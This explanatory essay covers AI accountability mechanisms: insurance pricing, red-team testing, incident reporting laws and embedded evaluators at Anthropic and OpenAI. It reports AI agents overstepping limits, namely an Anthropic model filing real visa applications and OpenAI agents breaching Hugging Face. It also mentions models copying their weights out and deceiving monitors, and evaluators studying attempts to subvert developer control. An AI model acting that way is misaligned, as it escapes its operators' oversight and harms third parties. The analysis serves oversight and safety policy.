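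Specialised insurers tend to do better than general ones because they get to know the industry they cover. Mutual insurers also have an advantage because their customers own them and benefit directly when losses fall. Trout reports that nearly all the best-known successes of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals. A mutual for AI developers could ease the shortage of expertise by borrowing its members' engineers, but it would also be inspecting its own owners. Trout would require any such insurer to have a high financial strength rating, so that it could resist industry pressure to charge too little.

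Clear and strict liability also helps. When the law is unclear, insurers can't tell what they will have to pay for, and lawyers may be a better investment than safety engineers. A negligence rule creates another problem if a single insurer covers the whole industry. If the insurer's researchers invent a better safeguard, courts may soon expect every developer to have it, and the insurer will then have to pay for those that don't. So it has reason to bring careless companies up to the usual standard, but less reason to raise the standard. Under strict liability, the insurer pays whether or not the developer was careless, so a better safeguard saves it money.

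Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions. It has a few large developers, but most American cases depend on negligence, the courts have settled little of the law, and the industry has no mutual insurer of its own. Trout does not expect the right kind of insurer to appear without government intervention, and proposes that governments require the largest developers to buy catastrophe insurance.

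### Why past claims say little about rare harms

Actuaries have a standard method for experience rating, which Mahler and Dean, in *Credibility*, and the textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* both explain. The method combines the customer's own losses with the average for its class, meaning similar customers:

premium basis = Z × own average loss + (1 − Z) × class average loss

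The premium basis is what the insurer expects to pay in claims each year, before it adds its expenses and profit. Z is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much weight the customer's own record deserves, and the formula for it is:

Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of years on record, and k is the random year-to-year variation in one customer's losses divided by the variation in true risk across the class. If luck explains most of the differences between customers, k is large and the record gets little weight.

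Suppose a developer had only one claim in the past three years, for $12 million, so its losses average $4 million a year. The average for similar developers is $1 million, and k is 27. Z is then 3 / (3 + 27), or 0.1, and the premium basis is 0.1 × $4 million + 0.9 × $1 million = $1.3 million. With no claims, the basis would be $0.9 million, so the $12 million claim raises it by only $400,000 a year.

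This small weight is sensible because the evidence is weak. One large claim in three years, or a clean record, could easily be luck. The evidence gets weaker as claims get rarer. Suppose all claims are the same size and developers average one claim each per 100 years, but their true rates vary with a standard deviation of half that average. Then k is 400, and three years of records get a weight of less than 1%. If developers instead averaged ten small claims a year, with the same relative spread, k would be 0.4 and three years of records would get a weight of 88%.

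Experience rating, which bases premiums on past claims, could work well for an agent that often refunds too much money. An insurer would soon see which developers' agents make this mistake and charge those developers more. But for a harm that might happen once in a century, nearly every developer would pay the average premium for its class whatever it did, unless the insurer had another way to tell safer developers from riskier ones.

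### Nuclear insurers

American insurers have had to price nuclear risk by inspecting plants, because serious accidents are too rare to price from claims. They formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, after the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to carry insurance. Trout writes that the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants it covers, and adds a surcharge to the premium based on what the inspectors find. According to Trout and colleagues, engineering reports can make premiums differ by up to about 40%. The surcharges correlate with the government regulator's reports and with a safety index that the operators' own institute usually keeps private, which suggests that the inspectors are measuring real differences in safety.

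The insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time, from 1975, was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of the actual record found that the insurers had been closer.

This is the best evidence that insurers can price a disaster before they have seen many. But premiums usually include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have been more cautious than well informed. The pool also had conditions that AI insurers lack, including a monopoly on some of the legally required cover and a limit on how much it would have to pay. Its engineers inspected plants that changed little between visits.

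### Using tests as loss data

AI systems change much faster than that. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that pace, it would double nine times in three years, and most of the claims collected over that period would involve products that nobody uses any more. If insurers took their usual approach of selling small policies and waiting for data, their data would always be out of date.

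They propose using tests of the system instead of claims. The insurer estimates how often a system fails, how much each failure costs and how much the customer uses it, then multiplies the three numbers. It adjusts the result for the system's safeguards, the industry that uses it, and the chance that a single fault will affect many customers at once.

Suppose testers give the refund agent 2,000 realistic requests, and it overpays on ten of them by an average of $60. If the retailer gets 100,000 requests a month, the insurer can expect about 500 overpayments, costing $30,000 a month. It can therefore price the risk before the agent handles any real refunds.

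The insurer can estimate how bad a failure could be by hiring people to attack the system, which is known as red teaming. They might try to talk the agent into refunding more than its $100 limit. If they fail after a serious attempt, the insurer can be more confident that no single refund will cost much. If they succeed, the insurer knows that a much larger loss is possible.

Tests can also reveal differences between similar products that a class average would hide. Trout and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from different companies' models. The models were of similar age and ability, but the results varied widely, apparently because their safeguards differed.

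Since systems keep changing, the report recommends repeating the tests about every three months and doing a full audit every year. Customers would get a chance to fix problems between two rounds of the audit, and those that didn't would pay more or lose their cover. Later, model and cloud providers could automatically send insurers data such as which model a customer is using, whether its content filter is on, and how often its agent moves money. This monitoring may matter more than the quarterly tests because audit findings go out of date quickly.

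The approach depends on the tests resembling real use. If the tests had not included an order shipped in two parcels, the refund agent would have received a clean score. Developers whose premiums depend on a test score will also have a reason to train their systems to do well on that test.

When failures are common, an insurer with a bad test would keep receiving claims for AI agents that scored well. It would lose money and have to change the test. Process audits lack this kind of correction. If failures are rare, though, the insurer may use a bad test for years without finding out, just as an auditor might.

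### Letting insurers choose the auditor

Weil compares verifiers chosen by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Securities issuers could shop around for the agency likely to give them the best rating, which put pressure on agencies to be lenient. A government could revoke the licences of AI verifiers that are too generous, but it would need the technical expertise it was relying on them to provide.

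Weil would have insurers choose the auditors instead. An insurer could employ the specialists itself or hire an independent firm, which would then work for a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to decide which models are safe.

The insurer would review the developer's operations every year, as it does with other businesses, or sooner if the developer began a major training run or made a model's weights available for download. Developers whose systems are hard to evaluate would pay higher premiums, which they could lower by making their systems easier to examine.

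Supporters of independent verifiers often point to Underwriters Laboratories, the private company whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil thinks its history supports his proposal better than theirs. Fire insurers backed the laboratory when it started in 1894, because electricity was new and they had to pay when buildings burned down, and it built its reputation while answering to them. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but Weil argues that this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want strict tests. An AI system, however, may do most of its damage to people who never bought it.

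Trout and colleagues give figures for one of the laboratory's later standards, which covers a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. The laboratory studied the technology in 1995 and published a standard in 1996, and the US electrical code began to require the devices in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell by about 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Other things that affect fires also changed in those 23 years, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the devices. The example shows how a private standard can become a public rule, but it is weak evidence on whether insurers choose better testers than manufacturers do.

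A weakness in Weil's plan is that developers would still choose their insurers, and could shop around for one that asks few questions and charges little. Weil answers that such an insurer will lose money. That is convincing if the claims arrive soon, but a careless insurer covering a once-in-a-century harm could profit for decades. Trout notes that insurers sometimes charge too little in a new market to win customers and gather data. Some scholars suspect that underwriters also undercharge for slow-developing harms, because their successors will have to deal with the claims.

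Weil concedes that, for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because such a catastrophe is unlikely and the insurer could not pay for it anyway. He would require insurers to publish their assessments of these risks, make them liable for false ones, and keep some government oversight.

### Learning from one another's claims

A single insurer sees only its own customers' accidents, but insurers can learn more by pooling their records, as they did in anaesthesia. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project, which collects confidential records of finished claims and looks for patterns in what went wrong. The society used the results to recommend safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid premiums 15–25% lower.

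Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Death and permanent brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 32% by the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment also came into use during this period, so the project was probably one of several causes. Still, it turned records of real harm into a list of things to check, which is difficult to do with process audits.

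Insurers could do the same for AI. American antitrust law allows them to pool claims data, but each has a reason to keep its data to itself, since knowing more than its competitors helps it set better prices. Trout and colleagues argue that keeping data private makes less sense for AI, where data goes out of date within months, and they want insurers to build a shared database of incidents.

They doubt that insurers can do this alone. A developer has little reason to tell its insurer about a near miss that could damage its reputation, and the near miss won't appear in a claims database because it led to no claim. The report therefore recommends that governments make disclosure of severe incidents mandatory and set up a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting the rest.

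## The case for mandatory incident reporting

Trout and colleagues want governments to require incident reports so that insurers can price AI risk properly. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who studies insurance, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, also want mandatory reporting, but they expect much less from insurers (*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025).

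Proponents of mandatory reporting argue that if courts made companies pay for more of the harm AI causes, companies would buy more insurance, and insurers would end up deciding which safeguards those companies need. To decide well, insurers need to know how often AI systems cause harm, what the harm costs, and which safeguards prevent it. For most kinds of AI harm, nobody has collected those facts. Companies rarely have to report failures, and a report could damage their reputation or invite a lawsuit. Sometimes even the victim doesn't know enough to report. If a criminal uses an AI tool to find a flaw in a company's software and write code that exploits it, the company and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

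Self-driving car crashes are an exception, because they happen in public and often enough to count. Schwarcz and Wolff are more worried about agents that send money to the wrong place, or chatbots that fail to alert anyone about a suicidal user. They expect that when insurers can't measure a risk, they will help customers limit their liability without making anything safer.

Schwarcz and Wolff base their case for mandatory reporting on two decades of cyber insurance. For most of that time, breaches of personal data were the main cyber incidents that American companies had to report, and most early cyber policies covered only those breaches. In 2022 Congress passed a broader reporting law for critical infrastructure, which they expected to take effect in 2026. They think such reporting could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators hadn't assumed that insurers and other private companies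 would collect the data.

This is a better argument against relying on insurers than against liability itself. A frontier developer with billions in revenue can pay ordinary damages without insurance, and it knows more about its own failures than any insurer does. But developers also lack data about one another's failures. In the pharmacy example, optimistic engineers declined a worthwhile safeguard because they believed the chance of harm was only 2%. Reports from other hospitals using similar agents might have changed their minds.

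Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators would struggle about as much as insurers to choose safeguards or plan for catastrophes. But a regulator can require every company to hand over its data, while an insurer that asks too many questions may lose the customer to a competitor.

### Comparing a safety framework with what happened

California's legislature based its frontier AI law partly on the work of an expert group appointed by the governor. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a system for reporting harmful events because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent all of them. Reports of these events can also show where a safety policy is wrong.

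A safety framework is partly a set of predictions about which harms are possible and which safeguards will work. Suppose the pharmacy developer's framework lists wrong drugs, wrong doses and attempts to trick the agent. Its safeguard against wrong doses is that a pharmacist reviews every unusually large order. A process auditor confirms that the rule exists and that pharmacists sign their reviews. In the first year, hospitals send the developer 40 reports:

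- In 22 cases, the agent ordered a wrong dose and the pharmacist caught it.
- In 6 cases, the wrong dose was too small to trigger a review, and a patient received it.
- In 3 cases, a hospital had switched off the reviews to save time.
- In 9 cases, the agent lost its connection, started again and ordered the same drug twice.

The 22 near misses suggest that the review works when it happens. The 6 wrong doses that got through show that the rule was too narrow. A compliance review would not reveal this, because everyone had followed the rule. The switched-off reviews are breaches of procedure that the auditor missed. The framework does not cover duplicate orders, so the developer should add them to it, and the next auditor should ask for a test in which someone cuts the connection halfway through an order.

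If the hospitals had reported only injuries, the developer would not have heard about the 22 near misses and would have had little evidence that the pharmacists' reviews helped.

The number of reports alone can mislead. Suppose hospitals send 40 reports in the first year, when the agent handles one million orders, and 60 in the second, when it handles two million. The rate has fallen from 40 to 30 per million, so the agent has probably become safer. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that raw counts depend on how readily people report incidents, how much they use a system, and how often each use causes harm. It proposes estimating use and harm separately, and classes a risk as "escalating" only if harm per use is rising while use is steady or growing. Developers seldom publish figures on use, so a reporting law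 would be more informative if it also required those.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, suggests that reports would also help judges tell foreseeable failures from new ones. Once the duplicate orders are on public record, another developer whose system makes the same error can't easily argue that nobody could have expected it. That makes its paperwork a weaker defence in a negligence case.

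### The aviation model

Supporters of incident reporting often take aviation as their model. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance to land, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. The airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976, the United States launched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from pilots, controllers and others.

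Reports to the system are confidential. They go to NASA, which can't punish pilots, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its database. People are more likely to describe a mistake frankly when their regulator won't learn who made it.

The system also offers limited protection from penalties. If the FAA discovers a violation some other way, it will normally waive the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who reported the event to NASA within ten days. Without it, a pilot who had broken a rule would be safer saying nothing. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

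The system exists mainly to collect near misses. They are far more common than crashes, so they can reveal a pattern before anyone dies. The United crew's experience was one such warning. Pilots also survive near misses and can explain what they were thinking.

Finally, the United States separates accident investigation from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board works out why a crash happened, but it can't fine anyone, and courts can't use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Witnesses have less reason to hide things from an investigator who isn't building a case against them. The board is also independent of the FAA, so it can say when the regulator's rules contributed to a crash.

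In US aviation, reporting near misses to NASA is voluntary, but operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Trout and colleagues propose much the same combination for AI.

### Whether protection weakens accountability

An obvious objection is that a company could use a report to escape punishment. A developer might skip a test to meet a release date, discover the resulting harm, and report it just before a newspaper does. If the report protects it from a fine, other developers will see that they can be careless without being fined.

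The aviation example doesn't answer this objection completely. Pilots are on the plane, so they have a strong reason to avoid mistakes whatever the FAA does. A developer's executives usually run no such risk. Pilots also mostly report unintentional mistakes, while a company may be reporting the result of a decision to save money.

It is also unclear how much companies would disclose in exchange for protection from fines. Suppose a law requires the pharmacy developer to report injuries, and the agent has injured six patients who think their illness caused the harm. If the developer reports the injuries, it expects to pay $20 million in damages. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, and it then pays the damages plus a $1 million fine. Silence therefore costs $2.1 million on average, far less than reporting, and waiving the fine for companies that report would not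 change that. The fine for hiding an injury would have to exceed $180 million for reporting to be cheaper.

Raising the chance of discovery would help more. If that chance were 50%, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough. This is a reason to protect whistleblowers, as California's law does for employees who work on the most serious risks.

A government could instead protect companies from lawsuits over incidents they report. That would make reporting much more attractive, but the six patients would lose their compensation. A compromise would keep the report itself out of court but let the patients use the logs and question the engineers. Hoefer explains that companies want something like this because a candid report may state what failed, what the engineers knew and when, which is information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

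This choice is easier for near misses, because there are no victims to compensate. A government could give developers strong protection for reporting near misses and much less for reporting injuries. Similarly, the aviation system excludes accidents from its protection. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the think tank GovAI, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and testing safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, with follow-up to check that developers have fixed the faults.

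### Reporting laws in Europe and the United States

Governments have so far asked for much less than aviation collects. The main differences are these:

| Rule | Events to report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Not covered |
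| EU Code of Practice, most powerful general-purpose models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The same, with 5 days for breaches | Breaches such as the escape of a model's weights |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from catastrophic risks, injuries from loss of control or stolen weights, some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Some deception by models |
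| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same as California | 72 hours | The same as California |
| US federal practices, October 2026 | Significant uninstructed actions by AI agents | Voluntary | Covered, with a separate definition |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for the other harms. If a hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose and a nurse catches the error in time, the company does not have to report it.

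The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Act's deadlines for reporting incidents remain, but for most companies they will take effect more than a year later than planned.

The amendment kept the separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained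 model) out of the developer's control. The Code therefore covers an event that might lead to a disaster but has not yet hurt anyone. After the initial report, developers send regular updates and a final report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), written shortly before the bill passed, its term "critical safety incident" covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The term also covers theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

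A model can also cause a critical safety incident without hurting anyone, if it uses deceptive techniques to "subvert the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer" in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The law otherwise leaves out near misses. If thieves copied a model's weights and the police recovered them an hour later, the developer would not have to tell the state. GovAI reports that Californian officials thought even the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold.

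The bill originally went further. The committee lists changes the bill's author made to win over opponents, including limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030. California still collects much of what an auditor would need to compare predictions with events. Large developers publish their safety frameworks, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents. But the law does not require anyone independent to make that comparison.

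It also restricts what others can learn from incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, state officials will publish only anonymous, combined information about them each year. This should make companies more willing to report, but the developer of a similar model may not learn enough to check its own model. Mengesha and colleagues find no requirement to make reports public in the EU or New York either.

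New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition but requires developers to report within 72 hours, as Illinois does. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have covered some near misses, such as a theft of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version uses California's wording.

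These laws would also miss many small failures with a common cause, such as the refund agent's overpayments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of the EU and Californian rules, which found no mechanism in either for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to report. Even the $84,000 total would fall far short of California's threshold.

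### The federal measures of October 2026

An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice form submitted visa applications on a real government website. The incident prompted the first action of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act fast to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting to the government.

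The demand came from the White House, not Congress, so it lacks the definitions, deadlines and fines in the state laws. Companies may still take it seriously. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The day after the meeting, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The definition covers training and testing as well as ordinary use, so it would include the visa applications.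 It excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent, because the agent was then following somebody's instructions.

The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If an agent tried to send its weights to an outside server and a network filter stopped it, the attempt would probably count as at least a near miss, but most of the European and state rules would not cover it.

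Under the practices, companies should also score the severity of each such event, preserve the evidence, strengthen their containment before restarting the agent, notify the government, share information publicly, and work with independent auditors and evaluators. A company that did all this would give its auditor a record of the times its safeguards had failed or nearly failed, which is better evidence than a signed policy. But no law requires companies to follow the practices, and those with the most embarrassing records have the least reason to do so voluntarily.

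In November, the task force began to discuss incentives for critical industries to report cyberattacks that use AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. It then urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report vulnerabilities and cyber incidents in good faith, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported from a think tank's newsletter. This safe harbour is like the one GovAI recommends, but it seems to be meant for companies hit by AI-driven attacks, not for developers whose models misbehave.

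## The case for testing systems before harm occurs

Lawsuits, insurance claims and incident reports all depend on something going wrong first, even if it is only a near miss. Some people think that is too late for the worst harms, which might happen without a smaller accident before them. They would rather fix the audit itself, much as a restaurant inspector who distrusts the cleaning log can put a thermometer in the chicken before any customer falls ill.

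An AI auditor would do the same by testing how the system behaves. The auditor would need enough access to know what to test and enough independence to report a bad result.

### Re-measuring pollution in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that a better audit can work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

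But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Before the experiment, plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–300, often less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were presumably making numbers up. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and moved a random half of them to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

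- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers picked at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

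The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the agency also re-measured a random sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked for plants under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from switching to more honest auditors.

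The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured pollution at every plant. The average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

Spot checks work partly because an auditor who cheats has to avoid getting caught every time. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and the agency has a 20% chance of re-measuring each one, the chance that it re-measures at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

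The researchers introduced all four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy itself helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Still, the audits became more accurate without anyone having to fall ill first.

### Four levels of assurance

AI has no equivalent of a pollution reading, and outside evaluators usually see only what the company shows them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers would know how far they can trust an audit's conclusions.

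- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and can speak mainly about one particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's own statements and can assess risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less on trust while covering all the relevant systems, processes and risks.
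- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The proposal makes AAL-1 the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 the near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the two highest levels. At higher levels, auditors would see more of the model's internals, the training process, the use of computing power and the company's governance records, and interview more staff.

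At AAL-1, the pharmacy agent's auditor might run test orders through the agent and read the developer's account of how it works. At AAL-2, the auditor might also question the engineers and read the developer's unpublished test results. At AAL-4, the auditor would need to be able to tell whether the developer had swapped in a safer model for the audit.

Under this proposal, each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions change. If the pharmacy developer replaced the underlying model, last month's result would expire instead of staying on the company's website for a year.

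Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, and they want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A government-approved body would audit the auditors. It would be modeled on the board that Congress created in 2002, after Enron and similar scandals, to oversee American accounting firms.

### METR at Anthropic

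Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. The evaluation company Apollo Research argues against this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Developers use models internally long before releasing them, and a misaligned model could do serious damage during that time. The danger also depends on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. According to Apollo, the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

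Apollo's solution is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with about as much access as an employee. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun to give this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether information falls into one of them.

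METR published its first results from this work in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

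Access to Anthropic's private risk report made a difference. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

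In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor checking only whether Anthropic had published the report it promised would have had no reason to raise this possibility.

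METR has also tested Anthropic's defences directly. It reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A written monitoring policy would not have revealed them.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less reason to slant the result, but no second agency repeats METR's measurements.

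### Four assessors at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

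METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than auditing.

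Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the most detail about its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can read models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can also request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. OpenAI must approve the staff. Transluce is not accepting payment, and writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

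OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information from what it publishes, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo worries about those models because their risks may arise long before release. OpenAI's board will receive the full findings through its safety committee.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not solely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

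The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give evaluators. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The narrower pilot could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

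### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The companies chose all of these evaluators. A Gujarat plant in the new system could not replace its auditor to get a better report, but OpenAI and Anthropic can decide whom to invite back. Refusing payment solves only part of this problem, because evaluators still depend on the companies for access. Transluce hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, and an evaluator in that position risks losing access if it displeases the company.

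Some evaluators do take the developer's money. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support them.

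A central pool like Gujarat's would be fairly easy to set up for AI. A state could charge each large developer a fee, hire the auditors itself, and pay a second team to repeat a fifth of their tests. Random assignment would be harder, because there are only a few frontier developers and few groups that can assess them. If two of five qualified auditors already work for a developer, only three are left to draw from.

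Auditors also need somebody to act on what they find. Duflo and colleagues think plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports, and this regulator punished offenders. If METR is right that Anthropic's models may have crossed the early-warning threshold, what happens next depends mostly on Anthropic.

### California's recommendations

In November 2026 California published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the recommendations call for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each company write its own. Companies would also have to undergo independent safety testing and verification during training,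 development and deployment.

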